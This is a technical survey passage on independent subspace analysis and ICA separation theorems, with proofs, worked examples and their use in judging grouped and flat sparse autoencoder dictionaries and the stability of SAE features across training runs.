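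In 2014 Lahat and Jutten, in *Joint Blind Source Separation of Multidimensional Components*, extended the comparison to several linked recordings. They simulated six, each a different mixture of ten sources in groups of one, four and five, and let each group depend on its counterparts in the other recordings. The sources were Gaussian with constant variance, so no method could have separated a single recording, but the links between recordings made the groups identifiable. Using 20,000 samples, they ran the same algorithm twice on each data set, once with the true group sizes and once with all sizes set to one. Over 100 trials, setting all sizes to one roughly doubled the average error as a share of each component's power, from 0.67% to 1.2% for the single source, from 0.29% to 0.58% for the group of four, and from 0.24% to 0.49% for the group of five.

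Again the researchers put the outputs of the second run into the correct groups themselves, so the loss came from the first step, not the clustering. In a separate test of 94 trials that varied only the mixing, the run with true sizes was also faster. It averaged 14,000 iterations against 25,000, though both numbers varied widely between trials. It also reached practically the same minimum every time, while the other run ended at slightly different values.

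### Dictionaries trained with groups

For sparse autoencoders, estimating whole subspaces means building groups into the dictionary before training. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with SASA, a design in which each dictionary unit is a group of several decoder directions. For each activation, SASA keeps a fixed number of groups and sets the rest to zero, so sparsity applies to groups, and the coordinates within an active group can vary together. A penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) lets the groups end up with different dimensions.

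Dalili and Mahdavi also give two mathematical reasons why a flat dictionary is unsuited to features with several dimensions. One concerns the number of atoms. If a feature fills d dimensions and the dictionary may use only k < d atoms at a time, the number of atoms needed for an error ε on a feature of size t is at least a constant times

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k).

If only one atom can be active at a time, with a coefficient of either sign, it takes 16 atoms to approximate a circle to within 10% of its radius and 158 to approximate it to within 1%. If two can be active at once, two atoms are enough. The condition k < d is rather restrictive, though. An SAE that keeps dozens of latents active can use two of them for a single circle, unless other features use nearly all of them.

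The penalty on the code also favors splitting a feature among many atoms. Suppose two perpendicular atoms already span the plane of a circle of radius one. Reconstructing a point at 45 degrees takes a coefficient of 0.71 on each atom, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A third atom pointing at that point can reconstruct it alone with a coefficient of 1, which reduces the penalty to λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, if the penalty is not too large, such additions lower the average loss for a feature spread evenly over a sphere, even though the original atoms could reconstruct every point. Their proof covers SAEs that penalize the sum of the latents, but not those that just keep the K largest.

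In Mistral 7B, 77 latents in an ordinary SAE and 8 groups in SASA responded to month names. Twelve of the latents carried 28% of the SAE's activation on these words, while two of the groups carried 67% of SASA's. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because a group spans more dimensions than a latent. In the leading group, the average positions of the months form a complete ring in calendar order. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, SASA showed less absorption, a defect in which a latent for a general concept is inactive on some examples because a more specific latent is active instead. SASA also predicted the members of a concept family better from a few coordinates, but its reconstruction was worse.

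Bilinear autoencoders make a different change, which *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) had already applied to the search for curved features. In the version that Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, describe, a latent is a weighted sum of squared projections,

z_i = c₁(w₁ · x)² + c₂(w₂ · x)² + …,

in which most of the weights c are zero. The directions w come from a dictionary that all latents share, and a penalty on the weights decides during training which directions each latent combines. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of the circle and have equal weights, z_i has the same value at every point of the circle, and any other perpendicular pair in the plane would give exactly the same latent. The latent therefore identifies the plane and leaves the axes open, much as ISA does. To see where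 on the circle a point lies, one has to project the activation onto the plane.

The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates, xxᵀ, instead of x. These products are the same for x and −x, so the overall sign of an activation is lost. The reconstruction error is also not directly comparable with an ordinary SAE's. Dooms and colleagues report that latents combining several directions reconstruct language model activations better than latents with a single squared projection. They also find that autoencoders trained under different structural assumptions recover the same subspace of the input with quite different dictionary entries.

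Neither set of results shows which route is better. That would require comparing a dictionary trained with groups to a flat dictionary of the same size whose latents are grouped after training, and no such comparison has turned up so far. SASA's advantage over an ungrouped SAE might shrink once related latents count as one unit. The comparison would be most informative with the control that Lahat used, which would give the flat dictionary the best available grouping, so that any remaining loss must come from the training rather than the grouping.

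### Group sizes and harder searches

Defenders of the two-step route can point out that both of Lahat's comparisons gave the whole-subspace method the true group sizes, which users rarely have. Lahat faced this problem when she used her method to separate the cosmic background radiation from our galaxy's emission in simulated sky maps. Several physical processes contribute to the galactic emission, but their number does not determine how many dimensions it needs, and she concludes that no single number of dimensions is correct. She tried several sizes, looking for one at which the error from a wrong size was negligible compared with the error from limited data. Lahat and Jutten reply that ICA also fixes the sizes in advance, by setting them all to one. This is fair for the first step, but the grouping in the second step can still be revised.

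The methods of Maehara and Murota and of Cai and Li don't need the sizes, but on noisy data they need a tolerance for which entries count as zero, and this affects how many blocks they find. They also take a lot of computation, because the number of entries in the unknown X is the square of the number of coordinates. Activations with 1,000 dimensions therefore lead to linear equations in a million unknowns. Dictionaries trained with groups avoid fixed sizes to some extent, since SASA can reduce the dimension of a group and training a bilinear autoencoder determines how many directions to combine, but changing the grouping still requires a new training run.

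Tichavsky and Koldovsky start their block algorithms from the result of JD followed by grouping to lower the risk of stopping at a local minimum. They tested this on ten 20 by 20 matrices with four hidden blocks of size five, in 100 trials at various noise levels. One of their algorithms, which fits the block model directly to the matrices, tolerated more noise than the two-step method that gave it its starting point, but it needed thousands of iterations, while another of their algorithms typically needed 10 to 100. An older block method from the literature did poorly on the same problem from the same starting point.

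## When ICA keeps the subspaces apart

Grouping can't repair an axis that mixes two groups, so the two-step route needs ICA to avoid such axes. The theorem that Szabó and colleagues proved in 2006 rests on a condition that each group has to meet by itself. Let u₁ to u_d be the coordinates of one group, and let w₁ to w_d be weights whose squares add up to one. The entropy condition is

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

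for every such choice of weights. The left side is the entropy of the group's projection onto some direction. The right side is an average of the coordinates' own entropies, and a coordinate counts for more in it the closer the direction lies to its axis.

Suppose that the data are white, that every group meets the condition, and that the ICA cost has a minimum over the orthogonal matrices. Then, according to the theorem, it is enough to look for the ISA solution among matrices of the form

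W_ISA = P W_ICA,

where P only reorders the coordinates. The groups may have different dimensions.

### The proof

The proof combines the condition with Shannon's entropy power inequality. For independent variables X and Y that have densities, this inequality is

e^(2H(X + Y)) ≥ e^(2H(X)) + e^(2H(Y)).

For a Gaussian, e^(2H) is proportional to the variance. Variances of independent variables add, so two Gaussians give equality.

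A weaker form is enough here. Multiply X by a and Y by b, where a² + b² = 1. Multiplying a variable by a adds log |a| to its entropy, and therefore multiplies e^(2H) by a². The inequality becomes

e^(2H(aX + bY)) ≥ a²e^(2H(X)) + b²e^(2H(Y)).

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so taking logarithms and halving gives

H(aX + bY) ≥ a²H(X) + b²H(Y).

This is the entropy condition for two coordinates. Independent coordinates always meet it, so the theorem needs to assume it only within the groups.

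Now let W be the orthogonal matrix that turns the true sources s into some candidate coordinates y. Each yᵢ is a weighted sum of all the sources, and one can collect its terms by group. The terms from group m add up to c_m p_m, where c_m² is the total of the squared weights on that group and p_m is the group's projection onto a direction of unit length. The numbers c_m² add up to one, and the projections are independent because the groups are. The weaker inequality therefore gives

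H(yᵢ) ≥ c₁²H(p₁) + … + c_M²H(p_M).

Inside each group, the entropy condition bounds H(p_m) from below by an average of the entropies of the group's coordinates. Inserting these bounds brings back the original weights:

H(yᵢ) ≥ W_i1² H(s₁) + … + W_in² H(sₙ).

The last step is to add up these inequalities for all the coordinates of y. On the right, H(s_j) then has as its factor the sum of the squares in column j of W, which is one for an orthogonal matrix. What remains is

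H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) ≥ H(s₁) + … + H(sₙ).

The left side is the ICA cost of an arbitrary set of axes and the right side is the cost of the true axes, so no set of axes has a lower cost than the true one.

On the cylinder, the inequality holds by a wide margin. For an axis tilted by 45 degrees, the actual entropy is 1.38, while the weaker inequality gives a lower bound of 1.02 and the entropy power inequality gives 1.07.

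### Ties and Gaussian coordinates

The proof shows that the true coordinates minimize the ICA cost, but other axes might have exactly the same cost, so ICA isn't guaranteed to return the true ones. Szabó and colleagues mention only the harmless ties, in which the coordinates differ in order or sign.

Most of the harmful ties can be ruled out because the entropy power inequality is an equality only when the variables are Gaussian. Suppose that the entropies are finite and that some minimizer has an axis that mixes two groups. This minimizer has the same objective value as the true coordinates, so every inequality in the proof must be an equality. The projections of the two groups onto this axis must then be Gaussian, which gives them the highest entropy possible at unit variance. The entropy of each projection must also equal an average of the entropies of its group's true coordinates, and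 this average can reach the maximum only if every entropy in it does. Each of the two groups must therefore contain a Gaussian coordinate.

It follows that if at most one group contains a Gaussian coordinate, every minimizer keeps the groups apart. Each axis then lies inside one group, and since the axes are perpendicular, every group gets as many axes as it has dimensions. This is close to the rule for ordinary ICA, which allows at most one Gaussian source. (Whether the subspaces themselves are unique is a separate question and the subject of *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*.)

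A harmful tie could occur when two independent groups each consist of a Gaussian coordinate, g in one group and g′ in the other, and a non-Gaussian partner that fluctuates more strongly when the Gaussian coordinate is large. Even if both groups meet the entropy condition, ICA could return (g + g′)/√2 and (g − g′)/√2 instead of g and g′, because these mixtures are also Gaussian and have the same entropies. Each mixture depends on both partners, so the second step would then merge all four coordinates into one group.

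### Choosing axes inside a group

The entropy condition is stated for particular coordinates, but ISA does not determine the axes within a group. Szabó and colleagues therefore note that it is enough for the condition to hold along some set of perpendicular axes in each group. The theorem then applies to the coordinates along those axes.

Five equally likely points, one at the center of a plus sign and four at its tips, illustrate the difference this makes. Blurring each point slightly and equally in all directions gives the distribution a density. The blur adds the same amount to the entropy of every projection, and since the squared weights add up to one, it adds that amount to both sides of the condition. One can therefore ignore the blur and compare the entropies of the unblurred projections, in bits.

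Projecting onto an arm of the plus sign puts three points in the middle and one at each end, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. Projecting onto a diagonal puts one point in the middle and two at each end, which gives 1.52 bits. All other directions keep the five points apart and give 2.32 bits. The condition fails with the diagonals as axes, because the direction halfway between them is an arm, which has only 1.37 bits when the condition requires at least 1.52. It holds with the arms as axes, because both have the lowest entropy of any direction, so the average on the right side of the condition never exceeds the left side.

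The same reasoning covers every group with an orthonormal basis (a full set of perpendicular unit directions) along which the entropy is as low as possible. Szabó and colleagues use this to find sources for which the theorem holds. Independent coordinates also meet the condition, even if their entropies differ.

### Sources that satisfy the condition

An elliptically symmetric source has constant density on ellipses or, in higher dimensions, ellipsoids. Whitening turns these into circles or spheres, so each point is a random length times an independent, uniformly random direction. All projections of the whitened source have the same distribution and thus the same entropy. Any average of their entropies therefore equals that shared value, and the condition holds with equality for every direction. The ring is an example of such a source. Because neither the ring nor u has Gaussian projections,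 exact minimization of the entropy is certain to separate the cylinder's axis from its round cross-section.

For two-dimensional groups, much less symmetry is enough. Szabó and colleagues show that the density only has to stay the same after a rotation by 90 degrees. Projections onto any two perpendicular directions then have the same distribution. Suppose that the entropy is lowest along some direction. It is equally low along the perpendicular one, and the two together are the basis that the theorem needs. The five points of the plus sign have this symmetry. So does any density of the form

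f(u₁, u₂) = g(|u₁|^p + |u₂|^p),  p > 0,

which Szabó and colleagues call L^p-spherical. It is constant on circles for p = 2 and on diamonds for p = 1. Larger values of p give squares with rounded corners, and smaller ones give four-pointed stars.

The argument doesn't carry over to three dimensions, even for a source with all the symmetries of a cube. One counterexample is a source with six equally likely points, at the tips of a three-dimensional plus sign. Its projection onto any of the three bars has four points in the middle and one at each end, giving an entropy of 1.25 bits. A direction with weights of equal size on all three bars separates the points into two sets of three, giving only 1 bit. There are four such directions, the long diagonals of a cube, and no two of them are perpendicular. With the bars as axes, the condition fails because it requires at least 1.25 bits along each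 diagonal. No other choice of axes meets the condition either.

The list of Szabó and colleagues also includes pairs of weakly dependent variables that satisfy a criterion published by Takano in 1995. It guarantees the entropy power inequality without independence. As *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities* (2007) sets it out, one adds independent Gaussian noise to the two variables and considers every noise level. For the noisy variables X₁ and X₂, let the score S(Xᵢ) be the derivative of the logarithm of the density, and let the Fisher information J(Xᵢ) be the average of the squared score. Write S₁ and S₂ for the corresponding derivatives of the logarithm of the joint density, and put

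A = (S₁ − S(X₁)) / J(X₁),  B = (S₂ − S(X₂)) / J(X₂).

Takano's criterion is that, at every noise level,

2E[S(X₁)S(X₂)] / (J(X₁)J(X₂)) ≥ E[(A + B)²].

If X₁ and X₂ are independent, then S₁ equals S(X₁) and S₂ equals S(X₂), and both sides are zero. The criterion yields an inequality for Fisher information. De Bruijn's identity expresses entropy as an integral of Fisher informations (*A conditional Entropy Power Inequality for dependent variables*), so it turns the inequality into a statement about entropy. Johnson later found a weaker condition that is also sufficient.

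The separation theorem needs more than a single application of the criterion. It requires the inequality for w₁u₁ and w₂u₂ at every pair of weights, and Szabó and colleagues accordingly ask that the criterion hold for all of them. This leaves very little. Negative weights are unavoidable, since two perpendicular axes can't both have only positive ones. Replacing X₂ by −X₂ at the same noise levels changes the sign of the left side and of B, so the criterion must hold in both of these forms:

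L ≥ E[(A + B)²]  and  −L ≥ E[(A − B)²],

where L is the original left side. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2E[A²] + 2E[B²]. A and B must then be zero, which is possible only if the two variables are independent. So if one applies the criterion to all weights, it covers no dependent pair at all. Dependent pairs can still satisfy the entropy condition, as the ring does, but one has to show it in another way.

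More recent work replaces such criteria with a correction. *A Quantitative Entropy Power Inequality for Dependent Random Vectors* (2025) derives an inequality of the same form as the entropy condition, except that the right side is smaller by a term that allows for dependence. A bound of this kind makes it possible to relax the theorem. If a group with d_m dimensions misses the condition by at most δ_m in any direction, the proof still works with δ_m subtracted inside that group, and after the final sum the true coordinates cost at most

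d₁δ₁ + … + d_M δ_M

more than the best axes. A small difference in cost doesn't mean that the axes are similar, however, so ICA could still return axes that mix the groups.

The theorem extends to complex variables with few changes. Szabó and colleagues define the entropy of a complex variable as the joint entropy of its real and imaginary parts. Multiplying the variable by w then adds log |w|² to its entropy, so the weights in the condition become |wᵢ|². Unitary matrices replace orthogonal ones. Complex sources whose distribution is unchanged by every unitary transformation satisfy the condition with equality.

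### Three points on a triangle

One simple source that violates the condition is three equally likely points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, blurred slightly as before. Its covariance is the same in all directions, so it is white after rescaling.

Projecting the triangle onto a line perpendicular to one of its sides puts two corners in the same place. The projection has two values, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and an entropy of 0.918 bits. Projecting onto a line parallel to that side gives three equally likely values and 1.585 bits. Take these two lines as axes and consider the direction at 60 degrees from the low-entropy one. Its squared weights are 1/4 and 3/4, so the condition requires an entropy of at least

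(1/4) × 0.918 + (3/4) × 1.585 = 1.418 bits.

But this direction is perpendicular to another side of the triangle, and its actual entropy is 0.918 bits.

No other choice of axes satisfies the condition. The triangle has three low-entropy directions, one for each side, and at least one of them lies off both axes. In that direction, the condition requires an average of the two axis entropies to be at most 0.918 bits. No direction has lower entropy than that, so both axes would have to be low-entropy directions. But the low-entropy directions are 60 degrees apart, so no two of them are perpendicular.

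The entropy condition is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary, so ICA can still work on triangles even though they violate it. It separates a mixture of two independent triangles if it minimizes the entropy exactly and the blur is slight. Among axes that each stay within one triangle, the best have 0.918 + 1.585 bits per triangle, or 5.01 bits in total. An axis that mixes the triangles carries the sum of two independent variables, one from each triangle. If either variable has three values, the sum has at least 1.585 bits. If both have two values, the sum has at least 1.39 bits, a minimum it reaches when both variables have the same gap between their values, so that some of the sums coincide.

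If none of the axes in a set of four perpendicular axes is a low-entropy direction of a triangle, each has at least 1.39 bits of entropy and the total is at least 5.57. If some are, there is at most one per triangle. Every other axis then takes three distinct values on at least one triangle, so it has at least 1.585 bits. The total in this case is at least 5.01 bits, and only axes that each lie in the plane of one triangle reach this minimum.

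In 2007, Szabó and colleagues tested the three-dimensional counterpart of the triangle. Two of each source's three coordinates were fair coins with the values 0 and 1, and the third was their sum modulo 2. Any two of the coordinates are independent, but together they determine the third. The four possible combinations are corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each coordinate has an entropy of 1 bit, but the projection onto the direction from the center to a corner has only 0.811 bits, because it separates one point from the other three. No two of the four directions of this kind are perpendicular, so the slightly blurred source violates the condition for the same reason as the triangle. FastICA followed by a grouping search still reached an average Amari index of 0.0017% on 5,000 samples of a mixture of two such sources.

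### A mixture that ICA gets wrong

Szabó and colleagues give neither a necessary condition nor an example in which ICA mixes the groups. In 2007 they wrote that it was an open question which sources satisfy the theorem, and in their 2012 review they still referred to a conjecture proven for some types of distribution. However, one can construct a mixture for which exact entropy minimization gives the wrong axes.

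Suppose five channels carry Gaussian noise. Occasionally a burst adds a large amount to one channel and subtracts the same amount from another. All pairs of channels are equally likely, in either order. The noise is slightly stronger in the direction of the channels' sum, so that the data are white. The bursts don't change this sum, so it is Gaussian and independent of everything else. The correct ISA solution has a one-dimensional group, the sum, and a four-dimensional group that contains the bursts.

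If the bursts are rare and large enough, the entropy along an axis is roughly that of the noise plus a fixed amount for each pair of channels whose bursts appear on it. ICA therefore favors axes on which few of the ten pairs appear. Each channel belongs to four pairs, so four pairs appear on its axis, and the counts for the five channel axes add up to 20.

Axes that respect the groups do worse. One of them is the sum, on which no bursts appear. The other four have weights that add up to zero, and a pair of channels is invisible on such an axis only if its two weights are equal. An axis can hide at most six pairs, which happens when one channel has weight 4 and each of the others has weight −1. Two such axes are never perpendicular, so the set can contain at most one. Every other axis hides at most four pairs. Counting a pair once for each axis it shows up on, the four axes have a total of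 at least 4 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 22, compared with 20 for the channels.

The individual channels thus have a lower total entropy than any axes that keep the groups separate, although every channel contains a part of the independent sum. Regrouping can't fix this, because any two channels share bursts and are dependent, so the second step would place all five in one group. The separation principle therefore can't hold for all sources if the first step minimizes the sum of entropies. However, the example matters little in practice. The bursts must be rare, so the difference in entropy is tiny, and an estimate from a recording of ordinary length might well miss it.

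### Practical ICA programs

Both the theorem and the five-channel example assume that ICA knows the exact entropy of every projection. Most programs replace the entropy with something easier to estimate, and this can change which sources are safe. A common substitute is kurtosis, which for a variable y of mean zero and variance one is

κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3.

It is zero for a Gaussian, and a program can look for the axes with the largest total of |κ|. For a sum of independent projections c_m p_m, the kurtosis is c₁⁴κ(p₁) + … + c_M⁴κ(p_M). Since c⁴ is never more than c² for weights up to one, the proof of the separation theorem works here as well, with the inequalities reversed. The condition inside each group becomes

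|κ(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d)| ≤ w₁²|κ(u₁)| + … + w_d²|κ(u_d)|.

The triangle violates the entropy condition but satisfies this one. Its kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, the same as the circle's, because fourth powers are too coarse to distinguish three corners from a ring. The tetrahedron also satisfies it. Its fourth moments match those of three independent coins, so a program based on kurtosis treats its coordinates as if they were independent. Even in the five-channel example, some set of axes that respects the groups has a total kurtosis about 16% higher than that of the individual channels. The entropy condition alone therefore can't show whether a particular program will keep two groups apart, because that depends on the measure the program uses.

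Real programs also work with finite samples and search for the best axes step by step, so they may stop at a local optimum. The theorem concerns only the global optimum and gives no rate at which the error falls with more data. In their 2007 experiments, Szabó and colleagues tested two mixtures with echoes. One contained six three-dimensional sources spread uniformly over geometric shapes, and the other contained ten two-dimensional sources whose densities were cartoon portraits. The error stayed roughly constant until the number of samples reached a threshold, then dropped suddenly and afterward decreased as a power of the number of samples. With 100,000 samples and the shortest echo, the average Amari index was 0.25% for the shapes and 0.37% for the portraits. These errors include those of the grouping search, so the experiments don't show how much of the threshold is due to ICA itself.

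## What is determined inside a recovered subspace

Even if ICA separates the groups, the coordinates it returns inside a group need not be the ones that generated the data. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* illustrates this with mixtures of a two-dimensional source and a one-dimensional one. In 100 runs, none of three ICA programs recovered the original mixing matrix, but two of them, JADE and Extended Infomax, found the right subspaces.

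No program could have done better except by luck. Let L be any block-diagonal matrix with one invertible block L_m for each group s_m of sources. Then

x = As = (AL⁻¹)(Ls),

I = E[(L_m s_m)(L_m s_m)ᵀ] = L_m L_mᵀ.

The first line is true for every such L. Each group of Ls depends on only one group of s, so the new groups are still independent, and A and AL⁻¹ fit the data equally well. The second line applies if the sources are white before and after the change, which requires every L_m to be orthogonal.

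The columns of A that belong to a group span the same subspace under all these changes, and the group's contribution to the recording stays the same, as in Cardoso's example of the mother's heart. After whitening, lengths and angles inside the group are fixed too.

### Irreducible groups

Independence between groups isn't enough to make the subspaces unique. If three groups are mutually independent, merging the first two gives a group that is still independent of the third. Merging everything into one group is also valid, though useless. Fixing the group sizes doesn't make the subspaces unique either, since four independent single sources can be split into two independent pairs in three ways.

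Requiring every group to be irreducible, meaning that no linear change of coordinates splits it into independent parts, rules out the merged answers. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) needs a similar requirement in a setting without statistical independence. It defines factors by how they act on the data, for example by affecting different pixels of an image. If a factor consists of smaller parts that also act separately, a learned representation can split it and recombine the parts arbitrarily. The paper shows that if the factors are irreducible and further conditions hold, each factor can be recovered up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear map.

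### The uniqueness theorems

Theis's first uniqueness result, from 2004, covered groups of equal size. In 2006 he introduced irreducible groups of any size and stated that the decomposition is unique, up to the order of the groups and a change of basis in each, if the data have a finite covariance and no independent Gaussian component, but he only sketched the proof. Gutch and Theis worked out more of the argument in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility* (2007) and returned to the theorem in a longer paper, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012). They point out that the dimensions of the subspaces are also unique, so it makes sense to estimate them.

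Independent Gaussian coordinates need separate treatment because any rotation of them is again independent. *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (Theis, Kawanabe and Müller, 2011) splits the data into a Gaussian part and an independent remainder, and proves that the two subspaces are unique exactly when the remainder has the smallest possible dimension. If the remainder is larger, it contains a Gaussian direction that could be exchanged for one in the Gaussian part. The general theorem first removes the whole Gaussian part and then decomposes the rest, so the axes within the Gaussian part remain undetermined.

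The harmful tie between two groups with Gaussian coordinates doesn't contradict this theorem, because each Gaussian coordinate depends on another coordinate in its group and so isn't an independent component. ISA has a single correct answer in that case, but minimizing the ICA cost isn't enough to identify it.

The proof's central claim is that however the data are divided into two independent parts, X₁ and X₂, each irreducible group must lie entirely in one of them. Suppose a group of dimension d drew on both parts. It would then be the sum of a vector computed from X₁ and a vector computed from X₂, ranging over r₁ and r₂ dimensions, both nonzero. Together the vectors must fill the group, so r₁ + r₂ is at least d. If r₁ + r₂ equals d, the two vectors occupy complementary subspaces, and axes along these subspaces would split the group into independent parts, which irreducibility forbids.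 If r₁ + r₂ is larger than d, the two subspaces overlap, and Gutch and Theis show that the group must then contain an independent Gaussian component.

Two single sources are enough to show where the Gaussian comes from. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the logarithms of their characteristic functions, E[exp(its₁)] and E[exp(its₂)], for t near zero. If (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent, then their joint characteristic function is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

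ψ₁((a + b)/√2) + ψ₂((a − b)/√2) = f(a) + g(b).

Differentiating once with respect to a and once with respect to b removes the right side and leaves

ψ₁″((a + b)/√2) = ψ₂″((a − b)/√2).

The two arguments vary independently, so both sides must be constant. ψ₁ and ψ₂ are therefore quadratic, which is true only of Gaussians. The proof uses the assumption about covariance here, because finite variances ensure that the second derivatives exist.

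Gutch and Theis also ran a numerical check, with 10,000 points from the edges of a cube and from a solid disk. They tried 200,000 random rotations of the five coordinates and measured the dependence between the first three and the last two by fourth-order cumulants. They found the correct solution and two false minima, in which one or two coordinates had been swapped between the groups. At first, one of the false minima looked better, with a dependence of 0.0107 compared with 0.0135 near the correct solution, so a coarse search can choose a wrong solution even though the exact one is unique. After a finer local search, the dependence fell to 0.0002 at the correct solution but stayed above 0.005 at the false ones.

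*Convolution Skew-t Distributions* (Chen, Hansen and Tong, 2026) models extreme movements in financial data using hidden sources that are independent groups of variables with heavy, lopsided tails. All variables in a group share a random scale, so large values tend to occur together. The probability that two parts of a group both exceed a high threshold r falls like r^(−ν), whereas independence would require r^(−2ν). Every group is therefore irreducible, and the uniqueness theorem applies. The distribution then determines how much each group contributes to the covariance and in which direction it is lopsided, but not the axes inside the group. Chen and colleagues choose the axes by convention and warn that individual coordinates can be compared only between results that use the same convention.

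### Axes in a circle, a square and a plus sign

On the circle, every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good ICA solution, so the pair a program returns depends on the sample and the starting point.

By contrast, when a source is spread uniformly over a square, ICA selects axes parallel to the sides. At unit variance, each coordinate has an entropy of 1.24 along the sides, for a total of 2.48, compared with 1.40 along the diagonals, for a total of 2.79. An ISA method that looks for a two-dimensional group doesn't single out any axes, because it minimizes the pair's joint entropy, which rotation doesn't change. However, the two coordinates along the sides are independent, so the square is reducible and counts as two single sources under Theis's definition. Its axes are meaningful regardless of which ICA program is used.

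The five points of the plus sign are irreducible. Independent coordinates would have to form a complete grid, with every value of one occurring with every value of the other, and five points can form a grid only if they all lie on a line. ICA still returns particular axes, but they depend on what the program optimizes. Entropy is lowest along the arms, so a program that minimizes entropy returns the arms. Kurtosis is −0.5 along an arm and −1.75 along a diagonal, so a program that maximizes its absolute value returns the diagonals. Two reasonable programs can therefore return axes 45 degrees apart, even though each returns the same axes in every run.

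An ICA axis can count as a separate source only if it is independent of all the others. Inside an irreducible subspace, an axis can still describe the shape of the distribution, as do the arms of the plus sign and the direction in which Chen and colleagues' sources are lopsided. But singling out such an axis requires a reason other than the separation. For the circle of weekdays, a change of basis can change Tuesday's coordinates, but it preserves the order of the days around the circle, except that it may reverse the direction.

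### Comparing two subspaces

Checking whether two runs found the same subspace requires a measure that does not depend on the choice of axes within it. If the columns of a matrix Q form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, the projection matrix P = QQᵀ sends every vector to its nearest point in the subspace. Replacing Q by QR, where R is orthogonal, gives QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ, so P depends only on the subspace.

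Suppose the first run returns the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the second returns

(0.707, 0.679, 0.198) and (−0.707, 0.679, 0.198).

Compared one by one, the axes seem to have little in common, since no cosine between the runs is larger than 0.71 in absolute value. The projection matrices are

```
P₁ =  1   0   0        P₂ =  1   0      0
      0   1   0              0   0.92   0.27
      0   0   0              0   0.27   0.08
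```

and these are nearly equal. The principal angles give more detail. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Their cosines are the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂, here 1 and 0.96. The two planes therefore share one direction and differ by 16 degrees in the other.

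The average squared cosine summarizes the overlap in a single score, which is 0.96 in this example. The score needs a baseline because large subspaces overlap by chance. Two random subspaces of dimension d in n dimensions have an expected score of d/n, which is 0.67 for planes in three dimensions and 0.002 for planes in 1,000 dimensions.

### Why a sparse dictionary prefers some axes

An SAE's loss usually depends on the axes. In a simple example, a feature lies on a circle of radius one and four atoms form a cross, so that nonnegative coefficients can reach every point. If the feature is spread evenly over the circle, the average penalty is 1.27λ for every orientation of the cross. If it has only four values, a quarter turn apart, the penalty is λ when the atoms point at those values and 1.41λ when the cross is turned 45 degrees from them. Both orientations reconstruct the data perfectly,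 so only the penalty differs. It is lower when the atoms point to where the data are dense, which may or may not be where the meaningful distinctions are.

The preferred axes can also be misleading. Suppose two independent features have perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present with strength one. ICA would return the two directions. An SAE with a spare atom can point it halfway between them and use it alone when both features are present. This lowers the penalty, just as extra atoms do on a circle, even if the features occur together only by coincidence.

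SAEs that keep the K largest latents do not penalize the size of the coefficients. If two atoms are always active together, with coefficients well above zero, we can turn both slightly within their plane and adjust the encoder to match. This changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active latents, as long as the same latents stay among the K largest. Such an SAE may therefore fail to determine some axes that a penalty would determine.

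### Agreement between training runs

Researchers usually measure agreement between SAEs by comparing single atoms. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts an atom as paired if its absolute cosine with some atom of the other SAE exceeds 0.7. Two perpendicular atoms still pass this threshold after any rotation within their plane, because each rotated atom is at most 45 degrees from the nearest original axis, which gives an absolute cosine of at least 0.707. In three dimensions, the absolute cosine with the nearest axis can fall to 0.577, so a rotation alone can leave every atom in a group unpaired.

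In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in their random seed. The overlap tended to be higher for smaller models and smaller dictionaries. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that the overlap is often below 50% and that broader semantic clusters may be more consistent.

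In the most detailed study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept the 64 largest. They counted an atom as reappearing in another run if some atom there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the atoms were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The unstable atoms were active on fewer tokens and contributed little to the reconstruction. Many responded to fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

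Gerasimov and colleagues then compared the spaces that the unstable atoms span. The main directions found in one run accounted for the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognize unstable atoms in one run worked about equally well on another. The atoms therefore fall in a similar region each time, but this region is large, with an effective dimension around 60% of that of the whole activation space. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%, so a match between them is weak evidence that small groups of atoms span the same planes.

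They also built artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, so a shared plane can make atoms unstable. Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain this low rate, because three evenly spaced atoms in a plane already come within the matching threshold of about three-quarters of its directions. Some of the learned atoms probably mixed the plane with other directions.

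Changing the type of SAE had a large effect:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable atoms | Stable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on latents | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Penalty on latents | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| K largest | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| K largest | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
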